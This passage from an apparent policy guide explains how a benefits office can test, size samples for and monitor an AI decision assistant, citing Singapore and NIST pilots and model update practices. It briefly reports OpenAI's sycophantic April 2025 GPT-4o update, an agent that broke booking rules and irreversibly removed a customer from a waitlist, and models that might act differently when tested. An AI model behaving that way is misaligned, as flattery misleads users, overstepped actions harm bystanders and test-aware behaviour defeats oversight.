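The benefits office shows why even equal error rates might not be enough. Suppose the assistant errs on 5% of applications in both language groups. Among the 4,000 second-language applicants, 160 of the 200 errors are suggestions to refuse someone who qualifies. Among the other 36,000, only 360 of the 1,800 errors are of that kind, and the rest are suggestions to approve someone who does not qualify. The chance of a wrongly suggested refusal is 4% in the first group and 1% in the second, a difference that a test counting only errors would miss.

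Raman and colleagues therefore recommend duties to gather and disclose information rather than requirements for particular outcomes, such as selection rates within 80% of each other. They want providers to study how their development choices affect fairness and to disclose whom they supply. They want deployers to disclose information about their users and to evaluate fairness in the model, in the decisions people make with it, and in society. They count anyone who builds a model into an application as a deployer, so in the invented example both the software firm and the office would have these duties.

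A provider's tests can still be useful to a deployer. Providers know that people use their models for hiring and public services, and could test for those uses. A weakness in reading a particular language will also show up in many different jobs. Raman and colleagues accept that a developer's general assessment of bias is a helpful starting point for those further down the supply chain. But they doubt that careful selection of training data can ensure fair results, because researchers understand little about how choices made in development affect people later. On that view, a provider's assurance that it balanced its training data is weak evidence that the model will produce fair results at the benefits office.

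### Predicting performance from an ability profile

Researchers have also tried to learn more from test results than an average score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure does not help predict whether the model will solve a particular question, easy or hard, even from the same competition. They propose describing questions and models on the same scales.

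The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, finding the relevant information, knowledge of social science, and volume. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with written descriptions and examples for every level. GPT-4o, a language model, then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. The researchers ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question's demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability.

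The predictions come from a small statistical program trained separately for each model. It takes a question's ratings and a rating of how easy the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that the model will succeed. The table shows how well this worked, averaged over the models with more weight on the stronger ones. The middle column is the probability that the program gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

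| Questions to predict | Right ranked above wrong | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

The last row is the relevant one, because the benefits office's applications are at least as unfamiliar as a new benchmark. The result is good for a method that needs no access to a model's weights, and on new tasks and new benchmarks the method beat two alternatives that predicted success from the text of the question. But a gap of four points is large when errors are rare. If the true error rate were 5% and the prediction were off by four points, the office would expect either 400 or 3,600 wrong suggestions a year, when the actual number would be 2,000.

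The most advanced model in the study, OpenAI's o1, is now old. On new benchmarks, the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as the leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is that the collection had too few questions that were too hard for the best models, and this problem has presumably grown since. It also had few questions about understanding other people and few that required interaction. The method rates only the model, so it would not detect a failed search through the policy manual, and none of its scales records who the applicant is.

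Cost is less of an obstacle, because a much smaller selection of the questions gave nearly the same ability profiles. *Scales++* (2025) builds on the same scales to choose small subsets of questions that can stand in for a full benchmark. The software firm could run such a subset on the language model through the provider's interface, but the office could not easily do so because it can reach the model only through the finished assistant.

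The office could still carry out the rating step without access to any model, using a few dozen invented applications that resemble its real ones. These might score high on volume and on spotting one relevant line in a medical note, but low on mathematics. If the provider's headline scores come mostly from mathematics and programming, the office would know before signing a contract that those scores measure a different kind of work.

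## What can a deployer learn by testing the model itself?

A deployer can measure its error rate with a local evaluation, which means running the complete system on its own cases. The test needs only black-box access, and it could supply the error rates that the benefits office left blank in its FRIA. Dalerci and colleagues, who built the benchmark for German public bodies, still want any model tested on local data before politically sensitive use. The office would be testing the finished assistant, not the language model alone, which suits its purpose because a wrong refusal does the same damage whichever part caused it.

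### Two chatbots that outsiders tested

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023. In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup reported that it had asked the chatbot ordinary questions about city law. The chatbot said that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. Ten Markup staff members asked the voucher question and got the wrong answer, though at least one other attempt produced the right one. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

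The reporters had only the access available to the public, so a city lawyer could have found the same mistakes in an afternoon of testing before the launch.

In a 2025 audit of the Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres, Canada's Auditor General tested Charlie, a chatbot the agency had launched in 2020. Charlie answered two of six tax questions correctly. Other publicly available AI chatbots got five right.

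Six questions are too few to estimate Charlie's accuracy precisely, since two right answers out of six are compatible with an accuracy of anything from 4% to 78%. They are still enough to discredit a claim that Charlie is highly accurate. If it had been right 90% of the time on questions like these, it would have scored two or fewer only about once in 800 such tests. The evidence that Charlie is less accurate than the other chatbots is weaker, because a difference of three answers out of six could easily be chance.

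Neither test could measure the error rate in ordinary use. The Markup was looking for failures, so the share of wrong answers it found would overstate how often a typical business owner was misled. To forecast 40,000 decisions, the benefits office has to choose test cases that are representative of them.

### From a feared harm to a count of errors

The office starts by turning each harm it fears into an error that someone can recognise on the page.

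| Feared harm | Error that a grader can recognise |
|---|---|
| An eligible person is refused | The assistant suggests refusal, but the correct outcome is approval |
| A disabled applicant loses an exemption | A medical note proves the exemption, and the summary omits it |
| An applicant cannot contest a refusal | The draft cites a rule that does not exist or does not apply |
| Second-language applicants fare worse | Any of these errors, counted separately for each language |

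The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a Singapore government non-profit that promotes AI testing, points out that standard measures of "faithfulness" differ. Some check that the source supports the answer, while others check only that the source does not contradict it. An invented exemption that the manual never mentions would fail the first kind of check but might pass the second. Average scores can also hide serious errors. A summary of a colonoscopy report can include nine facts out of ten and still be useless if the missing fact is the number of polyps. The office should therefore decide in advance which errors are serious and count those separately.

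Next the office draws a random sample of recent applications. Only a tenth of its caseload comes from second-language applicants, so a plain random sample of 300 would include about 30 of their applications. That is too few to estimate their error rate well, so the office should deliberately sample more. Suppose it tests 150 second-language applications and 350 others, and finds 21 errors in the first group (14%) and 14 in the second (4%). The error rate across the whole sample is 35 out of 500, or 7%, but second-language applications are over-represented in it. Weighting the two groups' rates by their shares of the caseload gives an overall error rate of 5%.

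Real applications contain medical notes and payslips, so the office needs a legal basis and a contract that covers the test before it sends them anywhere. Removing names protects applicants but could hide a bias triggered by names. Replacing them with invented names of a similar kind partly avoids this.

Two experienced caseworkers should then establish the right answer for each case, since the original decision may be wrong. They should work through each file independently and settle their disagreements with a supervisor, all before they see the assistant's suggestion, because caseworkers in the SNAP experiment often abandoned correct answers when a chatbot suggested incorrect ones. The office should also record how often the two disagree. If they still differ on 6% of files after discussion, the office cannot meaningfully report that the assistant is wrong on 3%.

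The office should run the whole system as staff would use it, with the scanned documents, the policy manual and the current instructions, and record the date and model version. It should run a sample of cases several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. It should also withhold some cases from the software firm. If the firm adjusts the assistant until it passes the cases the firm has seen, results on those cases are no longer a good guide to how the assistant will handle new applicants.

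People can grade 500 suggestions, but many organisations use another language model because it is faster. The grader must then be tested too. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong suggestions but also flags 5% of correct ones. If 25 of the 500 suggestions are wrong, it will flag about 46, roughly half of them correct, and the office will report an error rate of 9% when the true rate is 5%. Experts can correct for this by checking everything the grader flags and a random sample of what it passes. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, the accountancy firm PwC adds that a grader from the same model family as the assistant could be biased, although PwC had not observed this in its own work.

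The last step before launch is a pilot on live applications, in which caseworkers decide as usual without seeing the assistant's suggestions. In four weeks the office would collect about 3,200 pairs of decisions. An expert would only need to review the pairs that differ, plus a sample of those that agree in case both are wrong. The comparison would also show how often caseworkers make mistakes on their own, which the office needs to know to judge whether the assistant is an improvement. Amsterdam learned from such a comparison that Smart Check was no better than its staff. Real applications also give no sign of a test to a model that would behave differently if it detected one.

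A pilot in which nobody sees the suggestions can't show how staff will react to them. To find out, the office needs a separate exercise with planted errors, or a small launch with close checking.

### How many cases are enough?

If the office tests 300 random applications and finds no serious error, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 40,000 applications a year, that could still mean up to about 400 serious errors. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases tested gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

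When a test finds errors, the estimated error rate is more uncertain than many managers expect. Finding 25 errors in 500 random cases gives an estimate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.4% to 7.3%, or roughly 1,400 to 2,900 wrong suggestions a year.

This affects how the office should set its limit. The first section gave fewer than 25 errors in 500 suggestions as an example of a checkable forecast. An assistant with a true error rate of 6% would pass that test by chance about 15% of the time. If the office wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, it should accept no more than 16 errors in 500.

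Comparing two groups takes many more cases. Suppose the assistant errs on 5% of applications in one language and 8% in another, and the office wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)²

which comes to about 1,060 per group, or 2,120 in all. If the two experts together spend 20 minutes on each file, that is about 700 hours of work. It would also use up more than a quarter of a year's second-language applications. The invented office's actual gap, 14% against 4%, is much easier to find, and about 130 cases per group would be enough. So a modest test can expose a large disparity, but finding no significant difference in a modest test is weak evidence of equal treatment.

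The office can learn more from fewer cases by changing one thing at a time. Resaro, a testing firm, took 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant and altered them, for example by removing values or inserting numerical errors. The office could translate the supporting letters in 100 applications and leave everything else unchanged. Any change in the suggestion would come from the language or from the model's ordinary variation between runs, which repeated runs can measure. This test would show whether language affects the assistant's suggestions, but not how many real applicants it harms, because real second-language applications may differ in other ways.

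Rare harms are the hardest.

| How often the harm occurs | Times a year in 40,000 applications | Chance that 300 random cases include one | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 3% | About 30,000 |

Even specialists can underestimate how many prompts a test needs. In a guest article in the Singapore report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are needed for 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 63%.

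The office can test for harms that are rare only because the situation that triggers them is rare. Suppose a disability exemption applies to 2% of applications and the assistant misses it in 6% of those. That is 48 missed exemptions a year, but a random sample of 300 applications has only about a 30% chance of containing at least one. If the office instead collects 150 past applications with the exemption, it should expect about nine misses. Its staff know which exemptions exist and who depends on them, so they're well placed to choose such cases.

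Local testing can therefore measure misstated rules, missed exemptions, large gaps between groups and the share of bad suggestions that staff accept. It cannot usefully estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 applications for no known reason, such as one applicant's medical history appearing in another's file. The pilot of 3,200 live applications would help a little, since finding no such failures would put the upper limit at about 37 a year. For anything rarer, the office has to rely on prevention, such as strict file permissions, and on a quick way to remedy failures.

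### What happened when 17 organisations tried it

The largest published exercise of this kind is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and the testers had to examine the application, not only the underlying model. Banks, hospitals and an airport took part. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users.

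Most testers used a few hundred cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the exercises took the deployer and tester 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks. Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17. Standard benchmarks were rarely useful except for checking that public-facing products avoided offensive or dangerous content.

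The pilot is good evidence that organisations can do this testing, but not that their systems performed well, because the Foundation did not ask for the results. Deployers were most concerned about inaccuracy and much less about unfair bias, perhaps because so many of the products helped staff with internal tasks. One exception was MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates, where the tester compared outcomes by sex, by race and by the two combined.

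Changi General Hospital's test is the closest to what the benefits office would do. The hospital's application read colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracted the important facts and recommended when the patient should come back. The hospital and the consultancy SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised past reports for which medical experts had supplied the right answers (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). They checked eight extracted facts and the recommendation separately against the experts' answers. SoftServe also wrote the medical guidelines into a conventional program to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

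The separate checks mattered because the recommendation was sometimes right even though one of the facts was wrong. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so a misread fact may not harm one patient but could easily harm the next. The benefits office could likewise check whether the assistant read the income on a payslip correctly before checking whether the applicant qualifies.

The exercise took around 30 hours. The case study does not disclose the error rate, but even with a perfect score on 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. According to the case study, 100 documents could not capture all the variation in such reports, and a future test might need more, for example 1,000, to validate real-world accuracy.

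Another Singapore hospital did publish a figure. According to the website of Pair, the government assistant that Changi's application also ran on, a team at the National Heart Centre used it to extract 19 items about each patient's other illnesses from the discharge summaries of 600 patients. It agreed with human auditors 96% of the time, so about 456 of the 11,400 items were wrong. The share of patients with a mistake in their record depends on how those errors were distributed. If they were independent, 54% of patients would have at least one. If they were concentrated in as few patients as possible, only 4% would. An office that reports accuracy per fact should also report it per person, since people experience the decision as a whole.

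Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes engagements of up to three months that end in a published case study or report. By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). One was a Thai bank group's internal chatbot, which testers tried in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A benefits office with many second-language applicants should do the same, because people mix languages in ways a test designer may not expect.

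The Singapore government also worked with Google on a four-month trial of AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. The trial covered three uses, including helping people apply for social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent could guide applicants and social workers through the process. The paper gives no error rate, so another agency can't use the result in a forecast.

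### What NIST's pilot adds

NIST has tried to measure how AI applications behave with real people as well as with fixed questions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used harmless tasks in place of serious ones. For example, avoiding television spoilers stood in for protecting private information, and planning a trip stood in for tasks where an application might confidently state falsehoods.

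Each application went through three kinds of test. Testers ran a few preset prompts, people tried to make the application break its rules, and ordinary users tried to use it to get something done. The full report (NIST, 2025) gives example risk scores out of 10, where higher is worse. Each column below is a different application, so scores are only comparable within a column.

| Who rated what | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
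|---|---|---|---|
| Expert annotators, preset prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Expert annotators, hostile testers | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Expert annotators, ordinary users | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary users' own ratings | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The trip planner looked nearly free of risk and the meal planner looked alarming when they were tested only on preset prompts. When people used the applications, annotators gave both similar risk ratings, between 3 and 4. Preset testing used only five prompts for the trip planner and eight for the meal planner, so a single odd answer could change the score a lot. Users also saw less risk than the annotators did in two of the three applications, which is another reason not to rely on staff satisfaction surveys.

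The ARIA pilot also shows how much work grading takes. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. They answered "unable to determine" 111 times when asked whether an application had broken its rules. Of the 630 definite answers, 29% were "yes". In a smaller set of calibrated judgements the figure was 18%, though the two sets may not cover the same conversations. A benefits office whose graders disagreed by that much would not know whether it had a serious problem.

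Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain that NIST combines the ratings in a tree, where each branch summarises the ones below it, so a reader can trace an overall score back to individual answers. They warn that the trees do not yet have advanced methods for expressing uncertainty, and so are better for describing one system than for ranking several. The same caution applies to a city choosing between two assistants after a few dozen conversations with each.

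NIST has since moved towards guidance that organisations can apply themselves. Its draft *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing a custom evaluation, and NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style tests in September 2026.

### What the office cannot see from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need access to more than inputs and outputs. It distinguishes several levels of access, which look like this for the benefits office.

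| Access | What a tester can examine | What the office could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The finished assistant (black-box) | Inputs and outputs | Error rates, gaps between groups, how staff react |
| The software firm's system | Instructions, retrieved passages, intermediate steps, logs | Whether the search, the instructions or the model caused an error |
| The model, with some technical detail (grey-box) | The probabilities it assigns to possible words, for example | How close it came to a different answer |
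| The model's internals (white-box) | Weights and internal calculations, with the ability to retrain | Perhaps behaviour that no test case had triggered |
| The provider's records (outside-the-box) | Training data, development methods, internal test results | Whether known weaknesses went unpublished |

Black-box tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so they cannot rule out a fault that an unusual combination of documents would trigger. They also cannot establish that the reasons an assistant writes down are the ones that produced its suggestion, although a tester can get a clue by changing a fact in the application and checking whether the suggestion changes. The results apply only to the version tested, and an update can make them out of date.

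In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders who have only public information often cannot determine the exact conditions under which a company developing the most capable models ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the next requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

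The benefits office does not need any of this access itself for its main forecast, the share of wrong suggestions on its own applications. That share depends on the model's inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to work it out from a model's weights. Amsterdam had full access, and its forecast was still wrong. Even a complete copy of the language model would be of little use to an office without the specialists to study it.

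The office does have a good reason to ask for the access in the second row of the table. When a test shows that the assistant misses an exemption, the office wants to know whether the search failed to find the rule or the model ignored it, because the remedies differ. The software firm can answer this by sharing the retrieved passages and logs, without involving the model provider. Testers in Singapore had trouble getting such access. In four of the 17 exercises, records of the steps inside the application were missing, and in five, confidentiality, privacy or security rules were an obstacle.

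Deeper access matters for dangers that no single deployer could find by testing, such as hidden behaviour or theft of the model. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have that access and publish conclusions that others can rely on. That seems better than asking thousands of city offices to inspect the same model.

### Staff and money

The obvious objection is that small deployers lack the resources for this testing. At 20 minutes a file, experts would need about 170 hours to work through 500 applications before anyone graded the suggestions. Those experts are the experienced caseworkers needed for the backlog. Most organisations in the Singapore pilot were much better equipped than a town hall, and the Sandbox's guidance implies that some testers had worked for free.

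Small places face a further disadvantage because a test's precision depends mainly on how many cases it includes, not on how many the office handles in a year. A town with 2,000 applications needs nearly as large a sample as the city with 40,000, but has far fewer decisions over which to spread the cost.

The objection is a strong argument against requiring every deployer to run a full evaluation, but a weaker one against doing any testing. Testing sixty random applications would take 20 hours of experts' time and have a 95% chance of exposing any error that occurs in one case out of 20. A handful of well-chosen questions would have caught MyCity's wrong advice on housing vouchers. For a city with 40,000 applications, 170 hours is about 15 seconds per application, which is hard to call excessive when a wrong refusal can cost someone a month's income.

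Several towns that apply the same national benefit rules could also build one set of test cases and correct answers together. Each would then add cases for its local policy manual and the languages its residents speak. Sharing the set would cut the most expensive part of the work, but each town would still need a local trial. In another health project in Singapore, the testers of a public chatbot called HealthHub AI concluded that fixed or universal test sets do not capture the context of a real application (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

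A deployer can also hire an outside tester, provided it can tell a competent one from a bad one. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms in May 2026, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes a proposed international standard for testing generative AI. Public money may also help with the fees. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) mentions plans to pay part of them, with testing in Singapore as one of the criteria. But the Sandbox keeps test results confidential between deployer and tester, so each new buyer of the same product has to pay to discover the same faults. A city that spends public money on a test could include in its contract the right to share the results with other cities.

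## How long does an assessment stay valid?

A local evaluation describes the assistant only on the days it was tested. The benefits office could test the assistant on 500 applications in March, file its assessment in April and be using a different language model by June, even though nobody at the office had changed anything. An assessment goes out of date when something it relied on changes, so no fixed period of validity suits every system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about a leading AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on and to withdraw the finding automatically when one of those conditions fails. A city office could do the same for its own forecast.

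### What can change after sign-off

| What changes | Example | Can the office see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The software firm moves to a newer model, or the model provider redirects the old name to a new one | Only if the firm passes on the notice |
| Safety filters and routing | A stricter filter cuts details of self-harm from summaries of medical notes | Rarely, unless staff notice the gaps |
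| The firm's instructions | The firm asks for shorter summaries, and the model starts to drop exemptions | Only if the contract requires notice |
| Connected documents | New income limits go into the policy manual | Yes, the office edits the manual |
| Connected tools | The income database starts to report monthly instead of weekly pay | Sometimes, through its IT staff |
| Caseworkers' habits | Staff stop opening the passages that the assistant cites | Yes, if it checks |
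| Applicants | A factory closes, and hundreds of people apply with redundancy payments | Yes |

The office can see most of its own changes but few of its suppliers'. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that itself stays the same. One of their examples is routing, where a company sends requests to different models depending on the user or the time of day. An office that ran its tests at night could therefore have tested a different model from the one its staff use in the morning.

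Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of leading systems were one-off, and that companies frequently updated the systems without giving assessors access to look again. An assessment can be out of date within days. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and, three days later, a fix for a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. The fix didn't change the models' names. Anyone who tested them on scanned payslips between those dates would have measured a fault that no longer exists, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. This update improved the models, but a deployer can't know whether an update has made a model better or worse until it retests.

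### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a bad update is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account. OpenAI began the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In under a week, ChatGPT users had used the old version, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

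The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the existing signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

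Business customers would have had little warning of the update, because OpenAI expected its effect to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. OpenAI later admitted that it had explained too little in its release notes. Staff using ChatGPT at work would probably have noticed more praise and less disagreement. A fixed set of neutrally worded test cases might have missed the change, since a model can become more flattering and still read a payslip correctly.

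In a benefits office, the harm would come when a caseworker who leans one way types, "This one looks over the income limit, doesn't it?" and the model goes along with it. The office can test for this by running the same 50 applications twice, once with a hint towards approval and once with a hint towards refusal, and counting how often the suggested outcome changes to match the hint. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

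### How long a model version lasts

The software firm can protect itself from unannounced changes by pinning, which means requesting a specific version of a model instead of whichever is newest. Pinning only postpones the change, because providers retire old versions. Retirement terms differ between providers, and even between two services of one company. The table summarises the terms published by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* as of late 2026, and those published by Microsoft and Google Cloud as of May 2026.

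| Service | Notice of retirement | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and possibly two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days, and normally 18 months after launch | Standard deployments switch to the replacement, unless the customer has opted out, in which case they stop working |
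| Google Cloud | Google announces a date after releasing the next stable version | Requests fail |

For safety or compliance reasons, OpenAI can give less notice than usual before it shuts down a model. On 14 October 2026 it told customers it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months, which is half the usual minimum notice for generally available models. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

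On Google's separate service for developers, by contrast, Google can redirect requests for one model to another. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it eight weeks later, on 8 October, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A product built on the old name would have kept working, but with a different model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, shows the same happening to Gemini 4 Argon. Google released that model in October, and on 1 December it gave two weeks' notice that it would send requests to another model.

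When a model is no longer available, it is better for an impact assessment if requests to it fail than if another model silently replaces it. Everyone notices an outage, and somebody has to choose a new model, whereas a replacement that keeps working gives staff no reason to revisit the assessment's forecast.

A deployer also has less time than the notice period suggests, because providers notify their own customers, and in this case the customer is the software firm. If the firm gets 60 days' notice and spends 40 adapting its product, the office has 20 days to retest. Microsoft typically allows a 30-day overlap between versions in its government clouds. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved standard regional deployments to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available for that type of deployment. A city that must keep applicants' files in one region could not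 have tested the new model on real files under the same arrangement before the switch.

Providers also release models quickly. OpenAI released seven general-purpose models in its GPT-6 family between 3 September and 17 November 2026, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. A firm that pins its model version does not have to follow each release. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, available for at least a year. But a firm that requests OpenAI's "chat-latest", a name that always points to a recent ChatGPT model, would have received a different model after updates in August, October and November.

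### What an agent adds to the forecast

So far the assistant only writes text for a caseworker to read. Suppose the software firm turns it into an agent that queries the income database, asks applicants for missing documents, updates their files and sends letters. The office would then also have to forecast what the agent does, including which records it changes and whether anyone can undo the changes.

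Errors can also accumulate over many steps. If the agent takes 12 steps per application and gets each right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will make at least one mistake on 11% of applications (1 − 0.99¹²), or about 4,500 a year. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, and the agent might correct others itself. Five tools and eight steps allow 390,625 possible sequences of tool calls (5⁸), and a 500-case test can cover only a tiny fraction. Most sequences would never occur in practice, but the office can't be sure which ones will.

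The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that agents may combine tools in unanticipated sequences and turn minor errors into major problems. The agencies consider it difficult to assess the security risks fully before deployment. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only once, at the start. The organisation's assessment might have been accurate at the time, but other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent, so an attacker who compromises a minor tool it uses can alter contracts and approve payments.

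An AI agent can harm someone who never used it. In a small case from August 2026, described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), a customer asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. In a benefits office, an agent might similarly close an incomplete application to clear a backlog.

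The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Deciding whether someone can pay the rent, partly on the basis of medical notes, is risky and sensitive, so the advice, read literally, rules out the office's agent. The advice concerns cyber security and does not ban such uses, and Singapore's government has already tried agents that help people apply for social assistance. Still, an office that goes ahead would need to justify doing so. One option is to let the agent collect documents but require a caseworker to approve anything that changes a file or goes to an applicant. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance similarly recommends human approval where errors would have serious consequences, including before an agent deletes critical records.

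### Keeping the forecast up to date

An office can keep its forecast current without repeating the whole assessment every few weeks, mainly by rerunning the 500-case test set whenever the model, the firm's instructions or the policy manual changes. A program can compare the suggested outcome, cited rule and income figure in each case with the earlier, graded results, so people need to read only the cases that differ. If 60 cases differ and each takes ten minutes, the review takes ten hours.

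The test set itself goes out of date. When income limits rise in January, some of the correct answers change, and the set will have no cases for a new kind of applicant. The office should replace some cases regularly but keep a stable core so that it can compare results over time.

Each month the office should also check a random sample of live cases, including those in which the caseworker accepted the suggestion. If the normal error rate is 3% and the office reviews 100 cases a month, treating seven or more errors as an alarm, it would get a false alarm about once in 32 months. If the true rate rose to 8%, the chance of an alarm would be 70% in the first month and 91% within two. If it rose only to 5%, the chance in any one month would be 23%. A sample this size can therefore reveal a large deterioration quickly, but the office needs the fixed test set to detect a small one.

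Complaints and successful appeals come late and miss errors that nobody noticed, but they can expose rare failures that no affordable sample would find.

The office should decide in advance how it will respond to each warning, because agreeing on a limit will be harder once staff depend on the assistant.

| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| 25 or more errors on the 500-case set | Stay on the old version, or suspend the assistant if that is impossible |
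| Seven or more errors in a month's 100 live cases | Suspend suggestions until supervisors know the cause |
| One applicant's information in another's file | Suspend at once |
| Successful appeals double in one language group | Test more applications from that group |

The limit of 25 is looser than the 16 errors the office should accept before launch. Suspending the assistant whenever it made more than 16 errors would cause too many false alarms, because an assistant with a true error rate of 3% would exceed that limit on about a third of reruns. It would reach 25 errors on only about 1% of them.

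Suspension is a realistic threat only if the office can manage without the assistant. Microsoft recommends that every application have a named person responsible for its model and a tested fallback. The office's fallback might be the previous model version, but the office should also make sure that caseworkers can still process 160 applications a day without the assistant, perhaps by having them do so for a day every few months.

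The office should keep a record that compares each forecast with what happened. If the office predicted that supervisors would catch 60% of wrong suggestions and they caught 35%, the next assessment should start from 35%. Without the record, a new manager could easily copy the old figure.

### When 3% becomes 5%

Suppose the software firm has improved the assistant, which now makes 15 errors on the 500-case set, or 3%. The firm then changes the language model, and the assistant makes 25 errors on the same set, or 5%. The office wants to know whether the update made the assistant worse or the increase is due to chance.

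If the two runs had used separate random samples of applications, the evidence would be weak. Even with no real change, a gap of at least two percentage points in either direction would appear about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change would extend from an improvement of 0.4 points to a deterioration of 4.4 points.

But the office used the same 500 applications both times, so it can look at the ones whose result changed. If the update made no overall difference, each of those is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. There must be ten more newly wrong cases than newly right ones, but many different pairs of counts would give that difference.

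| Newly wrong | Newly right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the update made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 18 | 8 | 8% |
| 25 | 15 | 15% |

Noise is an unlikely explanation if 12 cases are newly wrong and two are newly right, but a plausible one if 25 are newly wrong and 15 are newly right. Even then, an update that changes the result in 40 of 500 cases deserves attention. An office that recorded only the two percentages could not distinguish between these situations.

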